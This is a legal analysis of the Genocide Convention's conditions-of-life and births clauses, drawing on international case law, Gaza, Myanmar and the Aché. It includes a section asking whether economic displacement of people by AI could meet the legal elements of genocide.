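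They added a safeguard requiring the conduct either to belong to a "manifest pattern of similar conduct" against the group or to be capable of destroying the group by itself, as Case Matrix Network's *Art. 6(c) Conditions of life* sets out. A guard who starves one prisoner could therefore commit the act if other guards are starving the rest. This safeguard applies only at the ICC. The appeals chamber in Krstić's case found that customary law did not require such a pattern when the Srebrenica massacre took place.

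A policy that imposes the same conditions on every group gives prosecutors little evidence of intent to destroy one of them. The Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed millions of people in Ukraine and vast numbers in Kazakhstan and Russia. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin's government was attacking Ukrainians as Ukrainians. Those who think so point to measures such as the order of January 1933 that stopped peasants leaving Ukraine and the Kuban region to look for food. Those who doubt it stress the deaths in Russian grain districts. A general famine doesn't rule out genocide, because a government can make it worse for one people in particular.

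### "Deliberately" and "calculated"

The word "deliberately" excludes accidents and incompetence. If an agriculture minister's foolish reform ruins a harvest, the resulting famine is not deliberate, however many people die.

"Calculated" is harder, because it can mean either designed to destroy or likely to destroy. English lawyers have long used the word in the second sense. In disputes between traders, packaging is "calculated to deceive" if it is likely to mislead buyers, whatever the trader intended. The French text of the Convention, which has equal authority, uses *devant entraîner*, roughly "which must bring about". This favours the reading based on likely effects, though a French lawyer could also read it as referring to a plan.

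The drafting history favours reading "calculated" as requiring design. The Secretariat's draft referred to conditions "likely to result" in debilitation or death. In spring 1948 the Ad Hoc Committee replaced this with conditions "aimed at causing their deaths", and the Sixth Committee later chose "calculated". If the delegates had wanted likelihood to be enough, they could have kept the Secretariat's wording.

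In practice, judges consider likelihood because perpetrators rarely record their plans. The trial chamber in Brđanin's case assessed the objective probability that the conditions would physically destroy part of the group, based on the nature of the conditions, how long people endured them and how vulnerable the group was. Later trial chambers used this test where there was no direct evidence of a plan. Under the test, probability is evidence that the conditions were designed to destroy the group, but that design must still be proved. The chamber in Brđanin's case acquitted him of genocide because it found no proof of an intent to destroy.

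Both meanings of "calculated" often lead to the same verdict. Suppose a state builds a dam only for electricity, knowing it will dry up the wells of 20,000 herders, and does nothing to help them. The conditions qualify if "calculated" means likely to destroy the group, but not if it means designed to do so. Either way, the state isn't guilty of genocide, because it does not intend to destroy the herders as a group.

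The difference matters when someone who wants to destroy a group imposes deadly conditions for another reason. For example, a camp commander may plan to shoot all his prisoners eventually but underfeed them meanwhile because food is expensive. If the conditions only have to be likely to destroy the group, the underfeeding is itself a listed act. If "calculated" means designed, it isn't, because he underfed them to save money. The second reading seems better to me because it gives "calculated" its ordinary meaning and fits the history, but the ICC's member states didn't explain the word in their guide.

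### Whether anyone must die

Nobody has to die for the conditions-of-life clause to apply. The trial chamber in Stakić's case held that the clause "does not require proof of a result", as Case Matrix Network quotes it, and the appeals chamber in Tolimir's case agreed. For killing and serious harm, by contrast, prosecutors must prove that somebody died or suffered the harm.

Suppose soldiers hold 4,000 members of a group in a camp on 900 calories a day, planning to keep them there until they starve. After three weeks another army frees the prisoners, thin and ill but all alive. The soldiers have already committed the listed act, because they inflicted conditions that would have killed most of the prisoners if nobody had intervened. If the ration had been meagre but enough to live on indefinitely, the soldiers' cruelty would fall outside this clause.

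Deaths are still useful evidence. If a blockade has lasted two years and mortality has barely risen, its defenders will argue that it could never have destroyed anyone. High mortality weakens that argument, but it doesn't prove who caused the deaths or why.

### Why Croatia and The Gambia lost on this clause

In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015) the ICJ accepted the ICTY's examples, including deprivation of food, medical care, shelter or clothing. It held that the clause covers destroying a group without directly killing anyone, if the perpetrator "ultimately seeks the death of the members". Croatia cited abuses including rape, shortages of food and medicine, mass expulsion, restrictions on movement, forced labour and looting. The judges accepted that some of these abuses had occurred but did not find that they amounted to destructive conditions of life.

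Some observers thought The Gambia's claim was more promising. The Lowy Institute's *Starvation as a weapon*, published before the judgment, called the clause one of the Convention's least examined provisions and suggested that it might cover what had happened to the Rohingya, arguing that Myanmar had been dismantling their ability to survive long before the killings of 2017.

The ICJ found genocide on the basis of other listed acts, but in paragraphs 338 to 356 it rejected the claim about conditions of life. Elmahmoud explains in EJIL:Talk! that the court accepted expulsion and similar measures can fall under the clause. But it was not satisfied that the conditions in Myanmar were objectively capable of physically destroying a substantial part of the group, and it recalled its similar conclusion about Croatia. The evidence concerned restrictions on basic goods and essential services, according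 to deHahn.

The Rohingya case gives this conclusion some support. The Rohingya had lived under severe restrictions for years, and hundreds of thousands were still alive in 2017, when they fled. Such restrictions can keep people poor, sick and confined for generations without ending the group.

But the survival of the refugees is weaker evidence. Bangladesh and aid agencies provided most of their food and shelter. If a court treats a successful rescue as proof that the conditions were never lethal, it rewards the perpetrator for other people's generosity. The court should ask what would have happened to people under those conditions without the help that the perpetrator had no reason to expect. Myanmar could reply that some relief was predictable, because its forces drove the Rohingya towards an open border where earlier refugees had found help.

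The capability test also makes the clause harder to prove than killing. A soldier who shoots ten members of a group has committed the listed act of killing, and judges consider the size of the targeted part only when they turn to intent. If he starves the same ten, the court must also ask whether the conditions could have destroyed a substantial part of the group. The wording justifies some difference, since the clause refers to the destruction of the group, while Article II(a) refers only to killing its members. But the ICJ's approach is hard to reconcile with the ICC's guide, under which conditions inflicted on one person can be enough if they are part of a wider pattern.

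One clear advantage of an objective test is that the clause would not cover hopeless plans, such as a ruler's attempt to starve a people by banning one ceremonial food.

### The commission's findings on Gaza

Claims under the clause have done better before bodies with a lower standard of proof. In 2010 ICC judges issued an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, based partly on this clause, citing reports that his forces had contaminated wells in Darfur. The judges needed only reasonable grounds to believe the allegations.

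The UN Commission of Inquiry's *Legal analysis of the conduct of Israel in Gaza* (2025) used a similar standard, "reasonable grounds to conclude". The commission's members are independent investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. Their chair, Navi Pillay, had been one of the judges in Akayesu's case and was later The Gambia's appointed judge in the Myanmar case at the ICJ. The commission examined events from 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, to 31 July 2025, and concluded that Israel had committed genocide through four of the five listed acts, including inflicting destructive conditions of life.

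The commission's evidence on food is substantial. In November 2023, shelling reportedly damaged the last working flour mill in Gaza. By 21 December, fighting had damaged 24 of the 25 bakeries that supplied the World Food Programme. On 25 April 2025, the programme announced that its food stocks in Gaza had run out. More than 116,000 tonnes of food were waiting at the aid corridors, enough to feed a million people for up to four months.

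Medical care had also collapsed. In June 2025, 36 per cent of health facilities were working, almost all of them only partially. When Gaza's only dedicated cancer hospital closed in November 2023, about 10,000 patients lost access to treatment.

The commission inferred that the conditions were deliberate from the warnings Israel had received. The ICJ, for example, observed in March 2024 that famine was setting in and ordered Israel to ensure aid. The commission reasoned that the authorities knew what the restrictions would do and kept them in place. This is good evidence that the conditions were not accidental. It would also be enough for "calculated" if the word meant likely to destroy, but a court needs more than knowledge if it means designed to destroy. Elsewhere, the commission tried to prove an intent to destroy from Israeli officials' statements and the pattern of the military's conduct.

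The commission also stressed that people in Gaza were trapped. The same shortage is far more dangerous to people who cannot leave. In the Croatian and Myanmar cases, by contrast, most of those who lost their homes reached safety across a front line or a border.

Its treatment of schools is less convincing. The commission found that attacks had directly hit 403 of Gaza's 564 school buildings by February 2025. It counted the damage as a destructive condition of life partly because displaced families were sheltering in schools, which is a sound reason, since shelter is a necessity. But it also relied on the loss of education and concluded that Israeli forces had meant "to erase the Palestinian identity", and losing an identity is not physical destruction. The appeals chamber in Tolimir's case had called it a legal error to count mosques under this clause, and in 2007 the ICJ had also excluded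 the destruction of cultural heritage. The commission knew that courts usually treat attacks on schools as evidence of intent, but argued that these attacks should also count as a condition of life because of the role schools play in Gaza.

Israel rejected the whole report, saying that it "falsely accuses Israel of genocidal intent", according to Global Issues' *Gaza* (2025). Israel says its forces target Hamas, not Palestinian civilians, and that it has taken steps to let aid in. If the shortages were only a by-product of fighting, they would not meet the commission's definition of "deliberately", which excludes collateral effects. This defence is plausible for some damaged bakeries and roads, but much weaker for food that was already waiting at closed crossings, because someone had decided to keep the crossings closed.

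Israel said it halted aid in March 2025 because Hamas refused to extend a ceasefire on Israel's terms. Withholding food to put pressure on an armed group can be a war crime even if nobody wants to destroy the population. But after the Myanmar judgment, a military aim does not rule out genocide. A court would have to decide whether pressure on Hamas could reasonably explain how complete the restrictions were and how long they lasted. In June, the UN Commission of Inquiry (2026) added a paper on children, which examines preventable deaths that it attributes to the conditions Israel imposed.

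### South Africa v. Israel

The ICJ will not rule soon on whether Israel is responsible for genocide. South Africa brought the case in December 2023. Israel filed its main written defence in March 2026, South Africa has until November 2027 to reply, and Israel's next filing is due in May 2029, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Frykberg's *Gaza genocide* (2026) reported a new South African submission in September.

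The court's emergency orders of 2024 remain binding in the meantime. They require Israel to prevent acts of genocide and ensure that humanitarian aid reaches Gaza. When issuing them, the judges considered only whether the rights South Africa claimed were plausible and at risk, not whether genocide had occurred.

Some lawyers think the Myanmar judgment has improved South Africa's chances. Michael Becker, a former legal officer at the ICJ, says in Anadolu's *Myanmar genocide ruling offers ‘blueprint’ for South Africa’s case against Israel* (2026) that the ruling shows "it is not impossible to establish genocidal intent".

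That is right about intent, but the same judgment makes the conditions-of-life claim harder to prove. South Africa will have to show, with fully conclusive evidence, that the conditions could physically destroy a substantial part of the Palestinians. Population size should not be an obstacle, because in January 2024 the ICJ described the more than two million Palestinians in Gaza as a substantial part of the group. The parties are more likely to dispute how lethal the shortages were, how long they lasted and what Israel was trying to achieve.

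### "Physical destruction", and conditions that only reduce births

Courts read the opening words of Article II as covering physical and biological destruction, but the conditions-of-life clause mentions only "physical destruction". Suppose a government puts the men and women of a minority in separate labour camps for thirty years. It feeds them properly, treats their illnesses and lets them live to old age. Hardly any children are born, and the group dies out.

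The births clause most obviously fits this case. The conditions-of-life clause probably doesn't apply, because the ICJ's definition refers to a perpetrator who "ultimately seeks the death of the members". Everyone in the camps will eventually die, but not from the conditions there. If conditions that only prevented births were enough, the births clause would also be much less necessary.

A wider view has some support. In describing the clause, the appeals chamber in Tolimir's case referred to acts calculated to cause a group's "physical or biological destruction". It was adopting a trial chamber's summary, though, and the dispute before it did not concern births, so the phrase is a weak basis for departing from the text. A better argument is that the clause concerns the physical destruction of the group, not of its existing members, and a group with no living members no longer exists physically.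 But this argument would remove the distinction between physical and biological destruction throughout the Convention, and courts have kept that distinction.

In real cases, deadly conditions and falling births usually occur together. Hunger reduces fertility, causes miscarriages and kills newborn babies. The BBC's *Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, UN commission of inquiry says* reports that the commission counted what it called reproductive violence among the destructive conditions of life. If women and babies die because maternity wards have no fuel, the harm is physical as well as reproductive, and the clause can apply. Women who put off having children because they cannot afford a larger home may have far fewer children, but that condition threatens no one's life.

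### A checklist for the conditions-of-life clause

A finding of genocide under Article II(c) requires all of the following:

1. **Group:** the people affected belong to a national, ethnic, racial or religious group.
2. **Infliction:** someone imposes the conditions, or withholds necessities despite controlling access to them or having a duty to provide them.
3. **Conditions of life:** people lack what they need to survive, such as food, water, shelter or medical care, or have to work to exhaustion. Killings and attacks on culture do not count.
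4. **Capability:** the conditions are severe and lasting enough to physically destroy a substantial part of the group, even if nobody has died yet.
5. **Deliberateness:** the conditions are not an accident or a side effect.
6. **Calculation:** the conditions are meant to cause physical destruction. Some lawyers would accept that they are likely to cause it.
7. **Intent to destroy:** the person responsible wants to destroy the group as such, in whole or in substantial part.

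The ICC also requires a manifest pattern of similar conduct against the group, or conduct that could destroy the group by itself.

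## Would being outcompeted by AI amount to destructive conditions of life?

Many peoples have dwindled after newcomers took the land and water they depended on, often without any central plan to kill them. These cases are the nearest precedent for humans being outcompeted by AI systems, which would gain the income, land and energy that people need to live.

### Settlers without a plan

By most estimates, at least 300,000 Aboriginal people lived in Australia when the British arrived in 1788. By the early twentieth century, fewer than 100,000 were left. Settlers and police shot many of them, but disease and hunger probably killed more. Sheep and cattle ate the plants people gathered, drove off the animals they hunted and fouled their waterholes. A farmer who fenced a river might have wanted only water for his sheep.

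Many victims of genocide die of starvation and disease after deportation has weakened them (Fein 2014), although historians often concentrate on the people whom perpetrators killed directly. A court therefore can't determine from the cause of death whether a genocide occurred.

In 1987 the Australian historian Tony Barta argued that a society can be genocidal even if its government is not. He borrowed the idea from Marx. A factory owner and a worker stand in a class relationship whatever they think of each other, and Barta thought settlers and Aboriginal people likewise stood in "a relationship of genocide" (quoted in *Political economy of genocide in Australia*). The settlers lived off the land, and its loss was destroying Aboriginal people. Even if a colonial government appointed officials to protect them, the destruction would continue because ordinary farming caused it. Many British writers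 of the period noticed that Aboriginal people were dying out and thought nobody could prevent it.

Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, argued that settlers mainly wanted land, whatever they said about race or religion, so Indigenous people got in their way simply by staying at home. Settlers try to dissolve native societies and build a new society on the same land, following what he called the "logic of elimination". Killing is only one way of doing this, and Wolfe described settler colonialism as "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal".

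A lawyer could accept almost everything Barta says about Australia and still have nobody to charge, because genocide requires a person who intended to destroy the group. It doesn't require a central plan. In the case of Georges Rutaganda, a Rwandan militia leader, the ICTR appeals chamber noted that a plan or policy is not "a legal ingredient" of genocide, though it helps to prove the crime. But a relationship between two populations doesn't establish that anyone had the required intent. If the relationship were enough, a shepherd who arrived last month would be as guilty as a settler who gave Aboriginal families poisoned flour.

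Jean-Paul Sartre, writing about the Vietnam War in the late 1960s, thought that no government would announce a policy of genocide after the Holocaust, so people had to infer the intention from the facts, as courts do. But he also thought that the planners might not be fully conscious of their intention, and international judges have not accepted an unconscious intent to destroy.

Aboriginal claimants made a related argument in the Federal Court of Australia in *Nulyarimma v Thompson* (1999). They said that politicians had committed genocide by sponsoring changes to the law on native title and by failing to seek World Heritage listing for the Lake Eyre region. The claims failed, mainly because no Australian statute then made genocide a crime. Even with such a statute, the claimants would have had to show that the politicians wanted to destroy Aboriginal people and not merely to help miners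 and farmers.

Barta's description would fit outcompetition fairly well, with data centres occupying the land instead of sheep. The comparison is unfair to AI companies in one way, because settlers took most of their land by force and without payment, whereas a company that buys a farm pays the owner, who may refuse to sell. But the farm's tenant cannot refuse, and neither can a people whose land the law treats as belonging to nobody.

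### The Aché of Paraguay

The Aché lived by hunting and gathering in the forests of eastern Paraguay. From the late 1960s, Alfredo Stroessner's dictatorship opened a road through the northern Aché's territory of some 18,000 square kilometres, and ranchers, loggers and poor farmers followed. *El genocidio aché* (Valiente, 2020) describes the killing of adults and the enslavement of children as a foreseeable consequence of this aggressive seizure of land.

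*The Aché* (Münzel, 1974), a report by a German anthropologist who had worked in Paraguay, documents ten raids between 1968 and 1971 in which armed parties killed at least 37 people and kidnapped at least 23 children. The authorities also forced Aché onto a reservation, where some died because food and medicine were deliberately withheld. Settlers were moving onto its 4,500 hectares, and Münzel thought the soil too poor to support the Aché there for long. Conditions improved after missionaries took over in 1972, but raids continued on the Aché still in the forest. Government spokesmen said they wanted "assimilation to our customs".

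Two human rights organisations took the case to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in 1974. Paraguay never replied. In *Case 1802 PARAGUAY*, the commission provisionally accepted in 1975 that the government's policy was "not a policy aimed at eliminating the Aché Indians", but one of promoting assimilation and protecting the Aché as far as limited resources allowed. Two years later the commission presumed that the reported killings and sales of children had taken place. It found very serious violations of the right to life and other rights, but did not call them genocide.

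At the UN in 1978, Paraguay's representative mostly denied the facts. He said that a nation so proud of its mixed ancestry could hardly be destroying an Indigenous people, but admitted that building roads through Aché territory had caused clashes. Uruguay, also a military dictatorship, made the argument about intent more directly. It said that the Aché had poor medical care because of unfavourable circumstances, not deliberate policy. The UN Commission on Human Rights ended its examination in 1981. Paraguay had not joined the Genocide Convention, so no state could sue it at the ICJ.

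Two American anthropologists, David Maybury-Lewis and James Howe, investigated for the US government's aid agency and found no evidence of a policy of extermination. Cultural Survival, which published their report in 1980, recalls that they thought the Paraguayan government's greatest proven faults were "sins of omission". The government had failed to protect the Aché, prosecute known manhunters and free Aché whom ranchers were holding in servitude. But Whitaker (1985), in a study for the UN titled *Revised and updated report on the question of the prevention and punishment*, listed the treatment of the Aché among the genocides since the Holocaust. According to Valiente, Whitaker wanted judges to infer intent even from criminal negligence or recklessness, a much looser test than courts use.

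In 2008, Paraguay's truth commission identified 179 Aché who had died in the manhunts or while the authorities were forcing them to settle, and estimated that 60 to 70 per cent of the Aché had died between 1960 and 1978. It concluded that the acts might match some of those in the Convention but that it could not prove an intent to destroy, though it added that this did not rule out genocide. An Aché federation tried again in Argentina in 2014, but the proceedings closed in 2017, according to TRIAL International's *Former Paraguayan officials*.

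The truth commission's caution about the ranchers is understandable, since many of them wanted land or child servants and would have been satisfied if the Aché had moved away. Its caution about the reservation is harder to accept. The administrators held the Aché captive and controlled their food, so withholding it would count as inflicting destructive conditions of life. A plan to assimilate the Aché also doesn't explain why anyone would let them starve. But lack of money, incompetence or indifference might, and under the ICJ's test a court could infer genocidal intent only after ruling those out.

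### How AI could price people out

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well because they needed people. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to labour, and consumers, most of whom earn their money by working, account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI did the work more cheaply, most of that income would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people need.

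Being outcompeted by AI could leave people relatively or absolutely disempowered. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may even be richer than before, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a very wealthy world. Only absolute disempowerment could fall under the conditions-of-life clause, because losing influence doesn't physically destroy anyone.

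People could end up there in several ways. AI businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing too expensive even as other goods became cheap. Suppliers might stop maintaining the farms, pipes and clinics that served poor customers. Governments might also lose their reasons to step in. They now need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. A government that could tax AI companies and automate its security forces would need its citizens much less and have less to fear from their protests.

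*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) later included the same scenario among other AI risks. It traces a path from widespread use of AI to people without viable jobs who are "unable to afford basic survival needs", and it classifies the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents. These labels are not legal findings, but prosecutors would have trouble finding a perpetrator in a future that fits them.

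The same taxonomy includes a variant in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. This variant might fit genocide law more easily. If a harvest fails in a country that AI has already impoverished, a few officials will have to decide who gets the remaining food, and a court can examine their reasons.

### An example with numbers

The figures here are invented. Suppose an office worker earns $120 a day and needs $30 a day to stay alive. Of that $30, $18 goes to land and energy, mostly through rent, heating and food, and $12 goes to everything else.

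An AI system then becomes able to do the same work for $60 a day. No employer will pay a person more than $60 for it, but the worker can still live on that. When the AI's running cost falls to $20, employers will pay her no more than that, and she can't live on it. A minimum wage of $40 would not help her, because employers would use the AI instead.

Now suppose that demand from AI companies doubles the price of land and energy. These made up only $5 of the AI's $20 running cost, so that cost rises to $25. They made up $18 of the worker's $30 cost of living, which rises to $48.

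| Stage | Cost of AI per day | Highest wage | Cost of living | Wage minus living costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before AI | – | $120 | $30 | $90 |
| AI can do the job | $60 | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| AI gets cheaper | $20 | $20 | $30 | −$10 |
| Land and energy double in price | $25 | $25 | $48 | −$23 |

Higher land and energy prices hurt the worker more than the AI because, in this example, she needs more of both for each day's work. If the AI used more than $18 worth, higher prices would narrow the gap between her wage and her living costs. Much therefore depends on how efficiently AI comes to use land and energy compared with a human body, which needs food and warmth.

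The decline might also come after a period of prosperity. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks and people do the rest, but wages collapse before AI can do everything. Good wages early on would therefore be weak evidence that people were safe.

### Reasons to doubt that people would starve

The table covers only income from wages. Someone who owns shares in AI companies may grow richer even as her wage falls to nothing. A farmer who owns his land can keep feeding himself whatever the land is worth, unless a tax on its market value forces him to sell. The people at risk are those who have only their labour to sell, including most of the world's poor today, and peoples without secure title to their land. In the 1970s, Paraguayan law had no adequate way for the Aché to own land collectively.

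Redistribution could support people who own nothing. Suppose 60,000 people each need $48 a day, or $2.88 million a day together, and AI businesses in their province make $30 million a day in profit. A tax of less than 10% on those profits would keep them all alive. If AI makes an economy as productive as its supporters expect, feeding people should become easier to afford.

A further argument comes from the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed in 1817 to explain why countries gain from trade. Suppose an automated workshop can make 100 chairs or draft 1,000 contracts a day, while a carpenter can make two chairs or draft one contract. The workshop is better at both, but it gives up ten contracts for every chair it makes, so its owners gain by buying the carpenter's chairs for anything less than ten contracts each. On this reasoning, people would still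 have work even if AI surpassed them at everything.

Ricardo's argument shows that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can live on the proceeds. If contracts sell for $1 each, the carpenter earns at most $20 a day, but she needs $48. Her bargaining position also depends on the workshop having limited capacity. If its owners can build a second workshop that makes chairs more cheaply than she does, they have no reason to buy hers.

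People could also trade only with one another, as they did before the AI economy existed. But a village that lives by growing its own food and mending its own roofs still needs fields and fuel, which it may no longer be able to afford.

Ownership and redistribution therefore seem much better protection than jobs. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge both, but they worry about whether governments would go on redistributing to people they no longer needed. They point to states that live on oil revenue and answer less to their citizens. Norway and Kuwait, which both have large oil revenues, do support their citizens generously. But Kuwait excludes many stateless people who have lived there for generations from benefits that citizens receive. A rich state that doesn't need its people may therefore have enough money to support them all and still exclude one group.

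*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The economic argument also requires that this progress make human work nearly worthless, that many people own nothing, and that governments stop helping them. All this could happen, but the last condition requires political decisions, which genocide law addresses more directly than it does prices.

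### Three versions of the same decline

Suppose the 60,000 people in the tax example are an ethnic minority living in a dry coastal province. Most are tenant farmers or office workers. They lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford enough food, water and medicine. Without help, most of them will die within a few years. The table applies the elements of the conditions-of-life clause, set out earlier, to three ways this could have happened.

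| Element | A market that nobody directs | A developer who expects the result | A government that withdraws support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Met | Met | Met |
| Infliction | Fails | Doubtful | Met |
| Conditions of life | Met | Met | Met |
| Capability | Met | Met | Met |
| Deliberateness | Fails | Probably fails | Met |
| Calculation | Fails, unless likely effects are enough | Fails, unless likely effects are enough | Met |
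| Intent to destroy | Fails | Fails | Met |

### A market that nobody directs

In the first version, hundreds of companies buy land, water and electricity in the province because each can make money from them. No company controls the supply, and none has a duty to feed the inhabitants. Each purchase raises prices slightly.

The infliction element is not met because nobody imposes the conditions or controls whether the minority can escape them. Intent is even more clearly absent, since the buyers would pay the same prices if the minority did not exist, and most of them may not know that it does. Barta might call this a genocidal relationship, and that would be a reasonable description of what was happening to the minority, but a prosecutor could not name a defendant.

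Suing the state would probably not help either. States must prevent genocide, but if nobody is committing one, a government that lets AI outcompete people in the market hasn't breached that duty. It may have breached other duties, such as those under treaties on the right to food.

The answer would change if someone used the market to destroy a group. Suppose one company bought the last wells in the province and refused to sell water to members of the minority at any price, because its owners wanted them to die out. Since the company would control the only supply, its refusal would count as inflicting destructive conditions of life, and the owners' aim would supply the intent. The refusal would also be evidence of that intent, because owners who turn away customers who can pay must want something besides money.

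Buying the wells and charging everybody a ruinous price would not be enough for genocide. The company would control access to water, so the infliction requirement might be met, but greed, rather than an intent to destroy the group, would still explain its conduct.

### A developer who expects the result

Suppose the founder of an AI company reads an internal forecast that his product will leave the minority destitute within ten years and that most of them will probably die. He believes it, regrets it and releases the product.

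Whether he inflicts the conditions depends on what his company does. If it only sells software to thousands of employers, his connection to the minority's hunger is remote. If it also runs the plant that supplies their drinking water, and raises the price beyond what they can pay, he is much closer to someone who withholds a necessity. In either case, their deprivation is a side effect of his business, so it is probably not deliberate in the sense the clause requires.

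The decisive obstacle is intent. Under the purpose test that most judges apply, the founder is not guilty because he doesn't seek to destroy the group. The test also excludes a person who merely accepts a risk of destroying the group, though some legal systems treat accepting that risk as a form of intent. Ambos reports in *What does 'intent to destroy' in genocide mean?* that scholars have recently challenged the purpose test.

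Scholars have proposed looser tests, but these might not cover the founder either. Under the knowledge-based test, as Valiente describes it, a person can be guilty if he knows that his acts belong to a campaign whose purpose is to destroy the group, even if he doesn't share that purpose. This would cover a clerk who schedules trains to a death camp only because it is his job. The founder's acts don't belong to such a campaign, since nobody else wants to destroy the minority. Another proposal would require purpose from leaders and only knowledge from their subordinates. The founder is a leader, so it would require purpose from him. Only something like Whitaker's test, which would accept recklessness, would clearly cover him.

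There is a case for going that far, because the minority die whether or not the founder wants them to, and a rule that excuses him gives companies a reason to keep their motives purely commercial. English law lets a jury find intent to kill if the defendant knew that death was a virtually certain result of his act. But the founder could seldom be that certain. His forecast depends on what other companies charge, how employers respond and whether the government acts over the next ten years. He could also reasonably expect someone to propose a modest tax, which would be enough to save everyone.

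If recklessness were enough for genocide, the crime would also cover ministers who approve dams and mines that they know will endanger a small people. Some of them deserve punishment, but calling all of them guilty of genocide would remove much of what distinguishes it from other grave wrongs. It seems better to deal with the founder through other laws, such as corporate negligence or manslaughter.

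The answer would be different if he needed the minority to disappear. Suppose its members have a legal claim to the water under the province, and he prices them out of food so that no claimants will be left. Even if he feels no hatred and wants only the water, he has chosen to get it by destroying the group. As Park explains in *Proving Genocidal Intent*, an ulterior goal such as territory doesn't cancel the intent to reach it by genocidal means.

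A good way to tell these founders apart is to ask how each would react if the minority found another source of food. The first would be relieved, because his product would sell just as well. The second would need another way to kill them. If a charity offered to feed the minority at no cost to the company and the second founder used his influence to stop it, a court would have strong evidence that he wanted them dead.

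### A government that withdraws support

In the last version, the government has been giving every household in the province food and a monthly payment, funded by a tax on AI companies. Ministers then decide that the country would be better off without the minority. They end the minority's payments and food deliveries, continue everyone else's, and wait.

This case meets every element of the crime, even though no soldier enters the province. The minority cannot buy food, earn wages or grow enough to live on, and the ministers cut off its supplies for that reason. The crime is complete before anyone dies because the clause doesn't require a result.

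Courts already accept that withholding necessities can amount to infliction if the perpetrator has a duty to supply them or controls access to them. The ministers control access because they run the only system that feeds these people. They can therefore meet this element, which might seem the hardest because they only stop giving something. A speaker for several non-governmental organisations supported Whitaker's proposal that the Convention should expressly cover "advertent omission", which means knowingly failing to act (United Nations, 1985), but states never added the words.

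Redistributing AI wealth protects people, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it also gives the state economic leverage over them. The more people depend on state support, the more ending that support would legally resemble a jailer's refusal to feed his prisoners.

Several changes to the facts would put this case outside genocide law. If the ministers ended support for all unemployed people in the country to save money, they would be abandoning the poor, who are not a protected group. If they wanted the minority to move to a neighbouring province where work and food were available, they would probably be guilty of forcible transfer instead. And if the minority could live on its own farms without the payments, the cut would be discriminatory but could not destroy anyone.

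The ministers would be unlikely to admit their aim, and would probably say that the money had run out. In a poor country, a judge might believe them. The Inter-American Commission made allowance for Paraguay's limited resources in 1975, even though the government had sent it no explanation. The excuse would be weaker in a country made rich by AI. If feeding the minority cost less than a tenth of local profits, the treasury was in surplus and the ministers had turned away foreign food aid, a judge would find it hard to believe they were short of money. If they had cut several programmes during a real financial crisis, their explanation might well be reasonable, and the charge would then fail.

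The case would be harder if nobody made the original decision. Suppose an AI system manages the welfare budget and, to save money, stops deliveries to remote districts, where most people belong to the minority. No minister notices for a year, and 3,000 people die. This is a terrible failure but not genocide, because no person intended it.

Then a doctor sends the responsible minister a letter listing the dead. The minister could restore the deliveries with one instruction. If he leaves the system running because he is too busy to read the letter, he still lacks the intent. If he reads it, sees that the minority is disappearing, and keeps the deliveries stopped so that the minority will disappear, he is inflicting the conditions from that day on. He could then be guilty of genocide, even though a machine first stopped the deliveries.

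## When is preventing births genocide, and could falling birth rates ever be?

Even a group whose members all have enough to eat can die out if none of them has children. The births clause, Article II(d), covers people who deliberately cause this.

The diplomats who wrote the clause had recent examples in mind. Doctors at Auschwitz had looked for cheap ways to sterilise large numbers of people, using X-rays and chemical injections. Rudolf Höss, the camp's commandant, told a Polish court at his 1947 trial that the experiments followed Heinrich Himmler's plans. According to the trial report in Case Matrix Network's digest, Himmler planned to end the Slav nations biologically while preserving the "outside appearance of natural extinction".

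If the plan had worked, the population figures might have looked like those of a people who had lost interest in having children. Such figures alone can't show whether somebody is preventing a group's births or its members are choosing to have fewer children.

Even the narrow reading of "destroy" includes biological destruction. Just Security (2021) published a memorandum arguing from the Convention's history that preventing births can be genocide without mass killing. A state that sterilises every woman in a group of 10,000 destroys the group as surely as if it had shot everyone, though the destruction takes a lifetime.

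### "Imposing measures"

The word "imposing" implies coercion. Case Matrix Network cites the International Law Commission's 1996 commentary for the view that voluntary birth control programmes fall outside the clause, even if a state sponsors them. A clinic that offers free contraceptives to a minority is not imposing a measure if its patients can refuse.

Planning alone isn't enough either. Israel tried Adolf Eichmann in 1961 under a law that copied the Convention's wording, and the Jerusalem court took "imposing" to mean putting measures into effect, "at least to the point of giving orders". The judges did not find this proved for sterilisation, but they convicted Eichmann over the Theresienstadt ghetto, where he had forbidden births and ordered abortions.

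The chamber that tried Akayesu gave the standard list of measures to prevent births in 1998: sexual mutilation, sterilisation, forced birth control, separation of the sexes and bans on marriage. It added that measures can also be psychological, since a woman may refuse to have children after being raped, and threats or trauma can lead other members of a group to the same decision.

*A Legal Analysis of Genocide by "Imposing Measures Intended to Prevent Births"* (2024) proposes a longer list that includes forced miscarriage, forced religious conversion and certain killings. Conversion is a doubtful addition because converts can still have children. Whether those children belong to the old group depends mostly on their upbringing, so the argument comes close to cultural genocide, which the drafters left out of the Convention.

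A measure to prevent births need not be permanent. The ICC can also try enforced sterilisation as a crime against humanity, but its guide to that offence excludes birth control "measures which have a non-permanent effect in practice". The births clause has no such exception, so forcibly fitting women with three-year contraceptive implants could be a listed act.

### "Intended to prevent births"

Preventing births is genocide only if the person who imposes the measures intends both to prevent births and to destroy the group. Under China's one-child policy, from about 1980 to 2015, the government limited many couples from the Han majority to one child, and local officials forced large numbers of women to have abortions or sterilisations. These coercive measures were intended to prevent births within an ethnic group, but they weren't genocide because the government didn't intend to destroy the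 Han.

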